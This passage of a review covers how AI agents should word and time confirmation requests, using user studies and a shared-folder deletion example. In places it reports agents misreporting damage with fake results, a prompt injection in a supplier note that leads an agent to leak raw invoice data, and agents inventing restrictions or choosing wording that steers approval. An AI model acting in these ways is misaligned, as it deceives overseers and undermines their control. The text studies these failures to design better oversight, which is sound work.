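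Only one of these remedies, the changing design, has a published test lasting weeks in which people made decisions. The evidence for attractors comes from single sittings, and the evidence for giving warnings a distinct look comes from a single sitting and the later field experiments. Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera (2026), in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, reviewed 17 studies of security warnings and found none that tested whether an effect lasted or carried over to new situations. They searched only for studies that used terms such as "learning" or "training" and missed at least some relevant work, including the app store experiment, but long tests are clearly rare.

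Constantly changing a warning's appearance also has drawbacks. Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, describe people who became habituated to a privacy assistant's prompts but also felt more confident using it as it grew familiar. Constant layout changes take away that benefit. And if the background turns red at random, red can't be used to mark dangerous actions.

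A distinct design reserved for serious actions avoids both problems. The manager would see it rarely, so it would stay unfamiliar for longer, and she could rely on it as a sign that the action is serious. It could also require a different response, such as marking the files to keep instead of pressing Enter. This combination draws on the spillover and attractor experiments, but neither tested it on an agent.

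### When the user is right to expect a harmless request

The manager may have stopped looking at the warnings, and she may also have learned, correctly, that nearly all of the agent's requests are safe. Changing a warning's appearance can make her look again, but it gives her no reason to think this request is more dangerous than the last.

Suppose she approves every request she doesn't look at. Let *a* be the chance that she looks properly at a harmful request, and *d* the chance that she refuses it once she has looked. Her unsafe approval rate is then

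1 − *a* × *d*

More attention helps only if the wording lets her tell this request from the harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new design doubles *a* from 30% to 60%. If the request makes the danger plain and *d* is 90%, her unsafe approval rate falls from 73% to 46%. If the request is so vague that *d* is only 10%, the rate falls only from 97% to 94%.

The fake Silverlight installer shows the difference between paying attention to a warning and believing it. Of the 53 people who saw the plain dialog and installed from "Miicr0s0ft", 44 couldn't identify the publisher afterwards. Of the 31 who installed after having to retype the name, only 8 couldn't. The other 23 had apparently noticed the strange spelling and installed anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A manager who trusts a classifier could make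 the same mistake even after reading the request carefully.

The app store experiment provides little evidence about users who have learned that danger is rare, because 37% of its warnings listed a forbidden permission, which gave the students good reason to keep checking. With an agent, one warning in 200 or fewer might signal real danger, and people may learn to ignore a changing design too if the changes almost never matter.

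The five-minute attractor experiment is closer to the manager's situation. Its participants had correctly learned that the line of text was irrelevant, yet most of those who had to swipe across it or retype it noticed at once when it began to matter. So people who have good reason to expect a message to be irrelevant can still notice when it isn't, at least when reading it is enough to know what to do.

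Korka and colleagues list principles from Microsoft's usable security team that fit this result. A warning should interrupt only when the user's involvement is essential and the user can realistically make a better-informed choice. A request to run `python3 setup.py` fails the second condition for most people, and a red background or a five-second delay won't change that. The request about the 214 files could meet both, because the manager knows whose work is in the folder, but only if it shows her what she is about to lose.

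## Does stating the consequence change the decision?

Designers often call any request that shows people what they stand to lose "consequence framing", but the term covers four different changes to a request. The request can name the outcome instead of the command, such as "delete 214 files" instead of `rm -r`. It can make the outcome concrete and personal by showing whose documents would be deleted. It can present the same choice as a loss or a gain ("you will lose these files" or "keep these files"). Or it can state how likely or severe the harm is.

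Most experiments on how to word consequences used warnings about websites and apps. They provide some evidence that concrete detail helps, but almost none that switching between describing losses and gains does. The closest test of telling people what an agent's action would lead to was a small one from November 2026.

### Concrete and personal harm

In *It is not about the design* (2012), Kauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues asked 30 people what they would do if a certificate warning appeared on the way to a website. Each person saw four warnings on different kinds of site, said whether they would log in anyway, and then named the risk. When people named a personal risk, such as someone spying on their data or taking their money, they said they would log in 12 times out of 61. When they named a technical risk or didn't know the risk, they said they would log in 17 times out of 45.

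Kauer and colleagues recommend that warnings describe personal risks, but they didn't test such wording. They asked people what they feared, and the answers may have depended on the site. People would have logged in despite the warning in 2 of 30 cases on banking sites and 15 of 30 on information sites. Someone who thinks of stolen money at a bank's login page may be reacting to the bank more than to the warning.

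In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine and colleagues changed the wording of browser warnings. According to Kauer and colleagues, one redesigned warning told people that an attacker was trying to steal the information they were sending. On the bank's site, significantly fewer people ignored the redesigned warnings than the browsers' own. Nine of the eleven people who heeded the warning about an attacker gave the security of their information as the reason. But that warning also looked more severe than the original, so the effect can't be attributed to the wording alone.

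David Modic and Ross Anderson tested wording more directly in 2014, using more than 500 people and malware warnings based on authority, social influence, a vague threat or a concrete threat. The vague warning told people that a page "might harm your computer", while the concrete one described "malware designed to steal your bank account and credit card details". Threatpost's *Using Psychology To Create A Better Malware Warning* reports that people mostly heeded the warnings whatever the text, but did so more often when it was concrete or appealed to authority. The concrete warning also described a worse harm, so this comparison can't separate the effect of concrete wording from the effect of a more frightening threat.

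Harbach (2014), in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, tried showing people the data at risk. At the time, Android phones listed an app's permissions in general terms just before installation. Harbach's version added examples from the owner's phone. If an app wanted access to storage, the screen showed the owner's photos one after another, with a warning that the app could delete them. For other permissions, it showed three of the owner's contacts, three recent calls or a satellite image of the phone's location.

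In the laboratory, 36 people used their own phones to install one of two similar apps, or neither, in each of six categories. In all six categories, more people installed neither app with the new screen, and the difference was significant in three. Harbach then repeated the test online with 332 people, who chose apps for a fictional friend and saw the friend's invented data. The table gives the results for four of the six online choices, with the ordinary screen first and the new screen second.

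| Permissions requested by the two apps | Chose the app requesting more | Chose the app requesting fewer | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 44.6% → 22.9% | 49.1% → 68.0% | 6.4% → 9.1% |
| 6 and 3 | 49.7% → 28.6% | 36.3% → 33.7% | 14.0% → 37.7% |
| 9 and 3 | 71.3% → 49.1% | 19.8% → 28.0% | 8.9% → 22.9% |
| 4 and 2 | 17.8% → 15.4% | 75.8% → 70.9% | 6.4% → 13.7% |

When one of the apps requested nothing, most of the people who rejected the other app switched to it. In the last pair, the favourite was a weather app that requested little beyond the phone's location, and most people still installed it. One said the request "makes sense". So although refusals rose in every row, the examples did not simply frighten people into refusing everything.

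The new screen also had rewritten descriptions and slightly larger headings, and everyone was seeing it for the first time. The online participants saw a stranger's data, so their result is evidence for concrete examples in general, not for personal ones.

Egelman found no such benefit in an experiment with the dialog that lets people log in to other websites with a Facebook account. Displaying the profile details the website would receive didn't make the dialog more effective, and he blamed habituation. Harbach points out that these people had already given the details to at least one online service, and that the details weren't abstract. If that explains why the findings conflict, examples help when they reveal something the person didn't know was at stake. The manager, for instance, already knows that the folder contains documents but may not know that nine of the "duplicates" are her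 colleague's.

A user will probably find it easier to think about files than about harm in general. In *How do non experts think about cyber attack consequences?*, Jones, Lodinger and colleagues had 33 students sort 50 consequences of cyberattacks into groups and label each group. In their labels, the students mentioned the thing affected 122 times and the attacker's action 114 times, but the result for the victim only 17 times. They also used concrete words for the first two, such as "password information" and "shuts down". This suggests that "deletes 214 files" is a better starting point for a confirmation request than "may disrupt your team's work".

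### Losses, gains and percentages

Prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk, says that people can choose differently depending on whether the same outcome looks like a loss or a gain. Malkin, Mathur and colleagues (2017) tested this on browser warnings in *Personalized Security Messaging*. They hired people online to review bank websites, one of which displayed a fake certificate warning. Most participants saw one extra sentence in bold, chosen at random from six. The gain version said that clicking "Back to safety" significantly reduces the risk of online fraud, and the loss version said that not clicking it significantly increases the risk. Another version put the reduction at 81.3%, a figure the researchers had made up.

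The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 662 people and then 614. The table shows the share who heeded the warning, and its last column pools the two rounds.

| Added sentence | First round | Second round | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Gain | 79.6% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Loss | 83.7% | 66.3% | 74.5% |
| Percentage | 76.8% | 78.1% | 77.4% |

Of the seven versions, the loss wording did best in the first round and worst in the second. With both rounds combined, people who saw it heeded the browser warning about as often as people who saw no extra sentence.

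The groups had roughly 75 to 100 people each, and Malkin and colleagues calculate that they would have needed more than 781 people per comparison to detect a small effect, so the wording could still matter slightly. But many people probably never read it. In the second round, only 35.0% could pick out the message they had seen, compared with the one in seven expected from guessing. Another sentence, which cited security experts, did worse than no sentence in the first round (65.6%) and about the same in the second (79.3%). That doesn't fit Modic and Anderson's finding that appeals to authority help.

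Giving a percentage worked no better. In the first round it seemed to persuade people who describe themselves as rational decision-makers, but this effect disappeared in the second. An agent would also struggle to give an accurate percentage in its request, because nobody knows the chance that the manager's team will miss one of those 214 files.

People take more care when the stakes are high, as Kauer's bank customers did, but telling them that the stakes are high may not have the same effect. In a survey for his thesis, Harbach asked people to name the worst consequences of various things they do online. Those who named a large financial loss rated its severity at 9.0 out of 10 on average but its likelihood at only 3.8. A label such as "high risk" has little effect on someone who accepts that the harm would be terrible but doesn't expect it to happen. The manager could judge the severity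 herself if she knew how many files were involved, whether copies existed and who last worked on them.

### When the danger is in an earlier step

The fact that makes an agent's action harmful may not be part of the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request that sending the file would break their rule.

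To find out what a reviewer needs to see, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 actions, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Each interface showed at least as much as the one before:

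- **Conventional request:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact arguments:** the description plus details such as the tool, the file and the recipient.
- **Full log:** all of that, plus the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- **Consequence statement:** the same facts as the full log, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated just above the buttons.

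For the invoices, the consequence statement began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and added that the proposed action would send it to the approved auditor. It didn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the statement with the instruction and decide.

| Interface | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
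|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first interface to the last. Adding facts accounts for 22.5 of those points, and organising them accounts for the other 8.3. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated reduction from organising the facts was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence statement probably helped, but with 20 people per group, it may have had no effect. It also appeared with highlighted events and a new layout, so even a real benefit couldn't be attributed to the statement alone.

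People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence statement than with the log. But the median time was twice as long as with the conventional request, and people rated the work as much more demanding. At 33.2 seconds each, 200 requests would take nearly two hours, so requests like these are practical only for an agent that rarely asks.

The approval rate for legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, or 7 fewer approvals out of 120. That loss is worth accepting when half the requests are harmful, as they were here. If the same rates held when only one request in 200 was harmful, the change would block about 38 more harmless actions for each additional harmful one it blocked. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely see a harmful request may behave differently, and they describe their analysis as exploratory. They don't say whether they assigned people to the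 interfaces at random.

The consequence statement didn't help in the most complex cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with the statement and 7 of 30 with the log. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

### Four principles for a request

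Hossain and colleagues built the last interface on four design principles, which would apply equally well to the shared folder.

The request should quote the user's restriction word for word from the stored original, so that the agent neither invents a restriction nor drops a real one. People forget exactly what they asked for, and an agent's paraphrase may be wrong. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found restrictions that nobody had set in some of the summaries agents write when handing over a task. In 46 cases, the agent had earlier linked the action with approval in its reasoning, often as a guess ("I might need approval"), and the summary presented this as a rule. The researchers also replaced a vague sentence in the agents' standing instructions, "Some actions need approval," with a precise one and compared 1,862 matched pairs of summaries. In 76 pairs, only the summary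 written under the vague sentence contained an invented restriction, while in 14 pairs only the summary written under the precise sentence did. Dropping a real restriction is worse, as Summer Yue found when her instruction to wait disappeared from her agent's condensed conversation.

The request should also describe the exact action that will run, including the actual file and recipient. If any of these change after the manager answers, her approval shouldn't carry over, and the software has to check again. Otherwise she could approve deleting one folder and lose another.

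Next, the request should state the consequence, meaning the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps that matter. The manager then doesn't have to search a log for the two events that explain the third.

The person asked to confirm an action should be able to check each claim in the request. In Hossain's interface, people could open the events behind the statement. If the software lacks some of the evidence, the request should list what is missing, because a confident summary that omits this could mislead the person more than the command alone.

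### Where the facts should come from

An agent's own account is a poor source for a consequence statement. Zhong and colleagues examined public reports of file damage and working attacks to see how the agents reacted. Where the reaction was clear, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, such as fake test results or invented data recovery steps. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

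An agent can also describe its intention accurately and still be wrong about the effect. In another of these reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many computers that character is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and the command deleted the whole directory. If the agent had written a confirmation request, it might have said "Delete the file named ~". A list of the affected files, taken from the file system, would have shown everything in the home directory.

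In the system Hossain and colleagues propose, a separate program records each action the agent actually takes, with its details and effects, without reading the agent's description of it. The program also tracks which files came from which others. When the agent writes a new file after reading three old ones, the program treats all three as ancestors, even if the agent copied from only one. This is overcautious, but it keeps report.csv linked to the raw invoices. A malicious note that misleads the agent still can't change the record.

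The experiment with volunteers assumed that the consequence statements were correct, so the researchers tested the recording system separately. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. Without the links between files, it caught 60.0% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it caught 37.5% of them and raised more false alarms. This last result suggests that a general warning about "sensitive actions" is a weak substitute for the user's actual words.

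The record can also have gaps. When the researchers withheld some events, the system caught 63.8% of these violations. A missed violation could be worse than no statement, because the reviewer would see a reassuring, well-organised summary that omits the crucial fact. Nobody knows how often people would notice the omission. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that shows reviewers wrong or incomplete summaries.

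Deletion is one of the easier cases. Without relying on the agent's opinion, ordinary software can list the files before they are deleted, compare their contents with those of other files in the folder, look up who last edited them and check whether the service keeps deleted files.

### The folder request, rewritten

The four versions below follow the four interfaces in Hossain's experiment. The details are invented.

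| Version | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Conventional request | Clean up duplicate files. `rm -r "/Team/to-remove"` |
| Exact action | Permanently delete 214 files from the shared folder "Team". *Show files* |
| Request and history | You asked: "Tidy up our shared folder." 2:05, renamed 61 documents. 2:20, sorted 340 files by year. 2:41, moved 214 files with matching names to "to-remove". Next: permanently delete those 214 files. *Show files* |
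| Consequence statement | You asked: "Tidy up our shared folder." This will permanently delete 214 files for everyone who uses it. 202 have an identical copy in the folder. 12 do not, and Marta was the last to edit 9 of them. *Show the 12.* Not checked: backups elsewhere. |

The conventional request repeats the agent's belief that the files are duplicates, which is what the manager needs to check. She could easily approve it without realising that it involves 214 files or that she can't get them back.

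She learns both from the exact action, in words she understands. This is the simplest kind of consequence framing, and a product could adopt it without tracking any history. But she still has to trust that the files are duplicates, unless she opens the list and recognises something.

With the request and history, she can see that she never mentioned deleting anything and that the agent compared only the files' names. An attentive reader would realise that two different documents can both be called "Budget final", but she would have to find that clue in the third entry of a list.

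The consequence statement narrows the manager's review from 214 files to 12. It also follows one of the Microsoft principles that Korka and colleagues list, which is to tell users what unique knowledge they bring to the decision. The software can find out that Marta edited the nine files, but only the manager is likely to know whether Marta still needs them.

Once the agent has worked this out, it hardly needs to ask about the other 202 files. It could archive those and ask only about the 12. Working out the consequence can therefore reduce how much the user has to confirm, as well as explain what they are confirming.

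The last version is also the longest, which is a drawback. *How to Design Browser Security and Privacy Alerts* (Shepherd and Renaud, 2018) reviewed 72 papers that offered design advice. The advice favours concrete explanations and stated consequences, but also short texts, and longer warnings had done badly in user testing. A designer who needs to shorten the last version should probably cut the total of 202 first, because it's the reassuring part.

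None of the versions contains a percentage, a warning about loss or a word like "dangerous". Malkin's results give no reason to add one.

### Vivid wording and overuse

Vivid wording could lose its force if every request uses it. Harbach expected this to happen to his own design, which included some drastic examples, such as the statement that an app could delete the owner's photos. Few apps would ever do this, and he warned that people will tire of a screen that routinely shows the most extreme possibilities if they never happen.

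Frightening people is also an unreliable way to keep their attention. In Harbach's online experiment, people who reported the most fear spent about five seconds longer on the permissions, whichever screen they saw, but reading for longer may have caused the fear. Jones and colleagues cite research in which appeals to fear didn't work. Korka and colleagues describe warnings that try to arouse fear, shame or empathy, and want them tested in everyday use.

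An agent's request has an advantage over these malware warnings because it can state what will happen, not just what might. Most people who ignore "this page might harm your computer" see no harm, so they learn to doubt the next warning. When the manager approves a request that says "This will permanently delete 214 files", the files are deleted every time. Repetition can still wear down her attention, but it shouldn't give her a reason to disbelieve the text.

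This advantage lasts only if the strong words are accurate. The word "permanently" should appear only when the software has found no way to restore the files, not when it is moving them to a recycle bin.

### When the agent chooses the words

An agent that writes its own requests could also steer the answer. "Remove redundant clutter to finish your tidy-up" and "Permanently delete 214 files" can describe the same command. If its training rewarded finished tasks, the agent could have learned to prefer wording that tends to get a Yes, like the first, even without a hidden motive.

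*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, covers a broader version of this problem in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measure how often a model uses manipulative wording separately from whether people change their beliefs or behaviour afterwards. Tests of confirmation requests need to do the same. Counting loaded words would show how often an agent tries to influence people. To learn whether it succeeds, researchers would have to compare how often people approve the same action when it is described in the agent's wording and in neutral wording.

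A fixed template removes much of the agent's opportunity to shape the warning. The product supplies the sentence ("This will permanently delete … files for everyone who uses …"), and the recording program fills in the blanks. The agent can still give its reasons for the action in a separate box that carries its name and appears below the facts. Templates work best for common actions such as deleting, sending and paying. The product may have no suitable sentence for an unusual command. It should then show the manager what it couldn't determine instead of letting the agent fill it in.

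An agent's choice of which facts to include probably matters more than how it words them. In Malkin's experiments, a persuasive sentence made no consistent difference. In Hossain's, people who got only a short description approved 55.0% of harmful actions, while those who also got the details and the history approved 32.5%. An agent that uses neutral language but leaves out Marta's nine files could mislead the manager far more than one that lists them and calls them clutter.

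## When should the agent ask?

An agent can describe a deletion perfectly and still ask about it at a bad time. In the folder example, the agent renamed documents at 2:05, sorted files at 2:20 and was ready to delete some at 2:41. It could have asked the manager a question before starting, partway through, just before the deletion or after finishing.

| When the agent asks | What she knows | What she can still prevent |
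|---|---|---|
| With the plan, at 2:00 | What she wants and what is off limits, but not what the agent will find | Everything, including wasted work |
| At an interval, such as 2:20 | Whether the renaming and sorting look right so far | The deletion, and later mistakes that build on earlier ones |
| Just before the deletion, at 2:41 | Which files will go, and that 12 of them have no copy | The deletion, but not the 40 minutes already spent |
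| At the end | The whole result | Nothing permanent, though she can reverse the renaming and sorting |

As the afternoon goes on she knows more and can prevent less, so different questions belong at different times.

### With the plan

An agent told to tidy up should ask early whether that includes deleting. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly the answers to such questions lose their value. They removed one piece of information from a task's instructions and gave it back to the agent at a set point in the run. They give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters.

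They used 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. The table covers the tasks that required online tools and shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never missing | Given at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Which data to use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

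Explaining the goal early in the task helped almost as much as stating it at the start, but by 70% of the way through, explaining it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about data keeps its value until about halfway. However, their figures suggest that most of that value was gone by 30%, although the groups were small.

Information about limits kept more of its value when it came late. On code-repair tasks, agents' success rate was 0.81 when they learned of a missing rule 10% of the way through, 0.68 when they learned of it 90% of the way through, and 0.56 when they never learned of it. But an agent can rewrite code that breaks a rule, whereas if the manager mentions at 2:45 that Marta's files are off limits, the agent may already have deleted them.

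When agents choose when to ask, they don't ask early. In another 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but a product can require the agent to ask at the start.

A question at the start also lets the manager rule out a whole approach. One of the programmers interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. An instruction like "Don't delete anything" at the start is much clearer than refusing a single command later.

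People often don't read plans closely. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. One skipped a section and later worked out that reading it would have saved 30 minutes.

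Even careful readers can miss a problem in a plan, because the plan can rest on facts it doesn't mention. One interviewee's agent planned a connection that a network restriction made impossible. Another team had recorded the restriction deep in its wiki. Felder and colleagues built a tool that shows a plan's assumptions and lets people edit them. The 16 developers who tried it said they had more control, and they spent longer reviewing.

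*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people fix mistakes, but in some tasks they made the plan worse. Taking part also didn't help them judge when to trust the result, probably because a wrong plan can look plausible.

Approval of a plan shouldn't count as approval of everything in it. For example, a user might approve a plan to "remove duplicates" because it sounds harmless, before anyone knows that 12 of the files aren't duplicates.

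### At intervals or only at the end

Many agents run a task from start to finish and leave the person to check the result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people each use existing agents for five tasks: planning a trip, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking in the video game *Overcooked*. The participants checked every step of their first task and only the final result of the other four.

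Zhou and colleagues found a pattern they call Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo. People looked at the result to confirm that it was right. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the fault by going through the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from the faulty step on. All 40 runs included confirmation, 35 included diagnosis, and 33 included correction.

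The most common fault was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one run, the agent listed July 4 as the start date it chose, but the screenshot showed July 9. In five runs, people failed to identify an error. Three of these were in *Overcooked*, where people saw that something was wrong but missed the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct it later.

Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. They didn't want to check everything either, and one said of approving every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

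Zhou and colleagues then looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. Suppose the person knows that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*[*i*, *j*] = *c* + *s* × *B*[*j*] + Σ *e*(*m*) × (*d*(*m*) + *f*(*m*) + *r*(*m*) + *B*[*m* − 1])

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, since any of them could be the first wrong one. The terms are:

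- *c*, the time it takes to check the result after step *j*
- *s*, the chance that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all right, which is the product of their accuracies
- *B*[*j*], the expected time for the rest of the task if the next check comes at the best point, or in symbols the smallest *T*[*j*, *k*] for any later step *k* (zero once the last step has passed its check)
- *e*(*m*), the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one, which is the product of the accuracies before it times its own chance of error
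- *d*(*m*), the time to diagnose the error by inspecting steps *i* + 1 to *m* one at a time
- *f*(*m*), the time to tell the agent how to fix step *m*
- *r*(*m*), the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*
- *B*[*m* − 1], the expected time still to come, given that only the steps before *m* are certainly right

The last term is there because the redone work can go wrong again. A computer solves the formula backwards from the final step, because earlier steps use the *B* values of later ones. The formula leaves out the time for the first run of the work, which is the same under any schedule. We can also leave out *f*(*m*) when choosing a schedule, because someone has to explain every fix no matter when the error is found.

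### A two-step example

Suppose a task has two steps, and each check, each inspected step and each redone step takes one unit of effort. Let *x* be the expected effort when step one has passed a check and only step two is in doubt. Let *y* be the effort of checking only at the end, and *z* the effort of making the first check after step one.

| | 90% accuracy per step | 50% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
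| Only step two in doubt | *x* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *x*), so *x* = 1.33 | *x* = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + *x*), so *x* = 4 |
| Check only at the end | *y* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *y*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + *x*), so *y* = 1.88 | *y* = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 2 + *y*) + 0.25 × (2 + 1 + *x*), so *y* = 8.5 |
| First check after step one | *z* = 1 + 0.9*x* + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *z*), so *z* = 2.67 | *z* = 1 + 0.5*x* + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + *z*), so *z* = 8.0 |

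In the second row at 90% accuracy, the person always makes one check. Step one has a 10% chance of being wrong. If so, she inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and she starts over with work *y* remaining. There is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that only step two is wrong. In that case, she inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and work *x* remains because step one is known to be right. Collecting the terms gives 0.9*y* = 1.69.

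If the agent is fairly accurate, an extra check after step one adds a unit of effort to almost every run and seldom finds a mistake, so checking only at the end takes less effort. If the agent is only 50% accurate, the extra check often stops step two from building on a mistake. The two schedules take the same effort when accuracy is about 62%.

This calculation assumes that the person keeps to one schedule after an error. The full formula assumes that they can switch to the better schedule, which lowers *z* to 2.59 at 90% accuracy and *y* to 8.25 at 50%, but doesn't change the order.

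Longer tasks follow the same pattern. For a 16-step image-editing task, the most efficient schedule has a check after nearly every step if accuracy is 70% or less, and a single check at the end if it is 99%. If some steps are more error-prone, the checks cluster around them.

### What 48 people did

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. The agent was a simulation, so its mistakes and speed were fixed in advance. Each person supervised three kinds of task, once with the schedule's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end.

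| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Overall, people finished 13.54% faster with intermediate checks, in 229 seconds instead of 265. They made more checks, but each took 38% less time because it covered only the latest steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. When asked whether the extra checks disrupted them, 77% disagreed.

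Nearly all of the time saved came from early errors. Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the error was in an early step and by about 2% when it was in the middle. For late errors, they added 4.5%.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of intermediate checks, because six of each person's seven runs contained an error. At the accuracies in the table, about a third of runs would have no errors, and an extra check in those runs only adds time. Zhou and colleagues also chose their settings to match agents that completed about 30% of multi-step tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and under the model, a more accurate agent needs fewer checks.

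They also suggest that a product could estimate an agent's accuracy from its record, asking for frequent checks at first and fewer after a run of successes. One participant compared this to supervising a new employee. The approach would work only if people noticed the failures. If the manager missed an error and approved the action, the software would count it as a success and ask her to check less often.

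### When redoing is impossible

The formula measures every error by the seconds it takes to redo the work. But if the agent deletes Marta's only copies, it can't restore them, and checking afterwards will only show the manager what she has lost.

Herley's test, which weighs effort against the harm it prevents, works for a single request too. Suppose the deletion is wrong with chance *q*, the loss is worth *L*, the request takes her time *c*, and she approves a share *u* of wrong deletions. Asking first is better than checking afterwards if

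*q* × (1 − *u*) × *L* > *c*

If a deletion could cause a loss with no upper limit, the agent should ask the user before deleting, however accurate it is, provided it sometimes makes mistakes and the user sometimes catches them. Greater accuracy justifies fewer checks on work the agent can redo, but it doesn't justify waiting until after the deletion to ask.

Most losses have a limit, and for those the agent's accuracy matters. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, and the manager responds like the people who saw Hossain's consequence statement, who spent 33 seconds per request and approved 24.2% of harmful actions. Asking first is then worthwhile if a wrong deletion would mean losing more than about 12 hours of work. If she approved 86.4% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold would be about 68 hours.

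A check in Zhou's sense also differs from a confirmation request because it reviews steps the agent has already finished. The manager could find everything in order at 2:41, and the next command could still delete the wrong folder. Zhou and colleagues mention permanent deletion as a risk their model doesn't account for, and they leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

Asking an agent whether to proceed just before it acts helps only if the deciding fact is in view. *SEAM* (2026) tested this on agents that operate websites, asking the agent whether to submit a page it was about to confirm. The question lowered harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and reduced harmless work by less than 3 points. Harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points when the deciding fact was on the page, but changed little or not at all when it was in an email the agent had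 read earlier.

This result is about language models, but the manager could just as easily forget at 2:41 a message she read at noon. The result also suggests an easy first step, which is for the agent to ask itself the question before interrupting her. This can't replace asking her, because most harmful confirmations still went ahead.

### In the middle of something else

The formula doesn't account for the disruption of interrupting someone's other work, because Zhou's participants only had to supervise the agent. The manager, however, may be halfway through writing an email at 2:41.

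*More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) measured how interrupting people affects their responses to warnings. Twenty-four people learned which app permissions were dangerous and were tested until they knew the list. Each person then accepted or rejected 54 permission warnings in a brain scanner, with about seven seconds for each. They went against their training 22.9% of the time when they had to keep a seven-digit number in mind while answering, 8.8% when the warning came just after they had recalled the number, and 7.4% when they had no number to remember.

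The last two rates don't differ significantly, so waiting until the other task was over removed almost all of the harm. During the interruption, the scans showed less activity in a region that people use to retrieve long-term memories. The people with the largest drops in activity tended to make the most extra mistakes.

Jenkins and colleagues then worked with Google engineers on a real Chrome message that offered to remove unwanted software. They hired 856 people online, supposedly to help archive videos, and showed each the message once, at one of nine moments.

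| Moment | Ignored the message |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| Waiting for a file to process | 24.5% |
| After a video | 43.8% |
| On opening the first page | 44.8% |
| Moving to another website | 46.3% |
| About to close the window | 74.5% |
| While typing | 77.9% |
| During a video | 79.4% |
| While copying a code | 87.2% |

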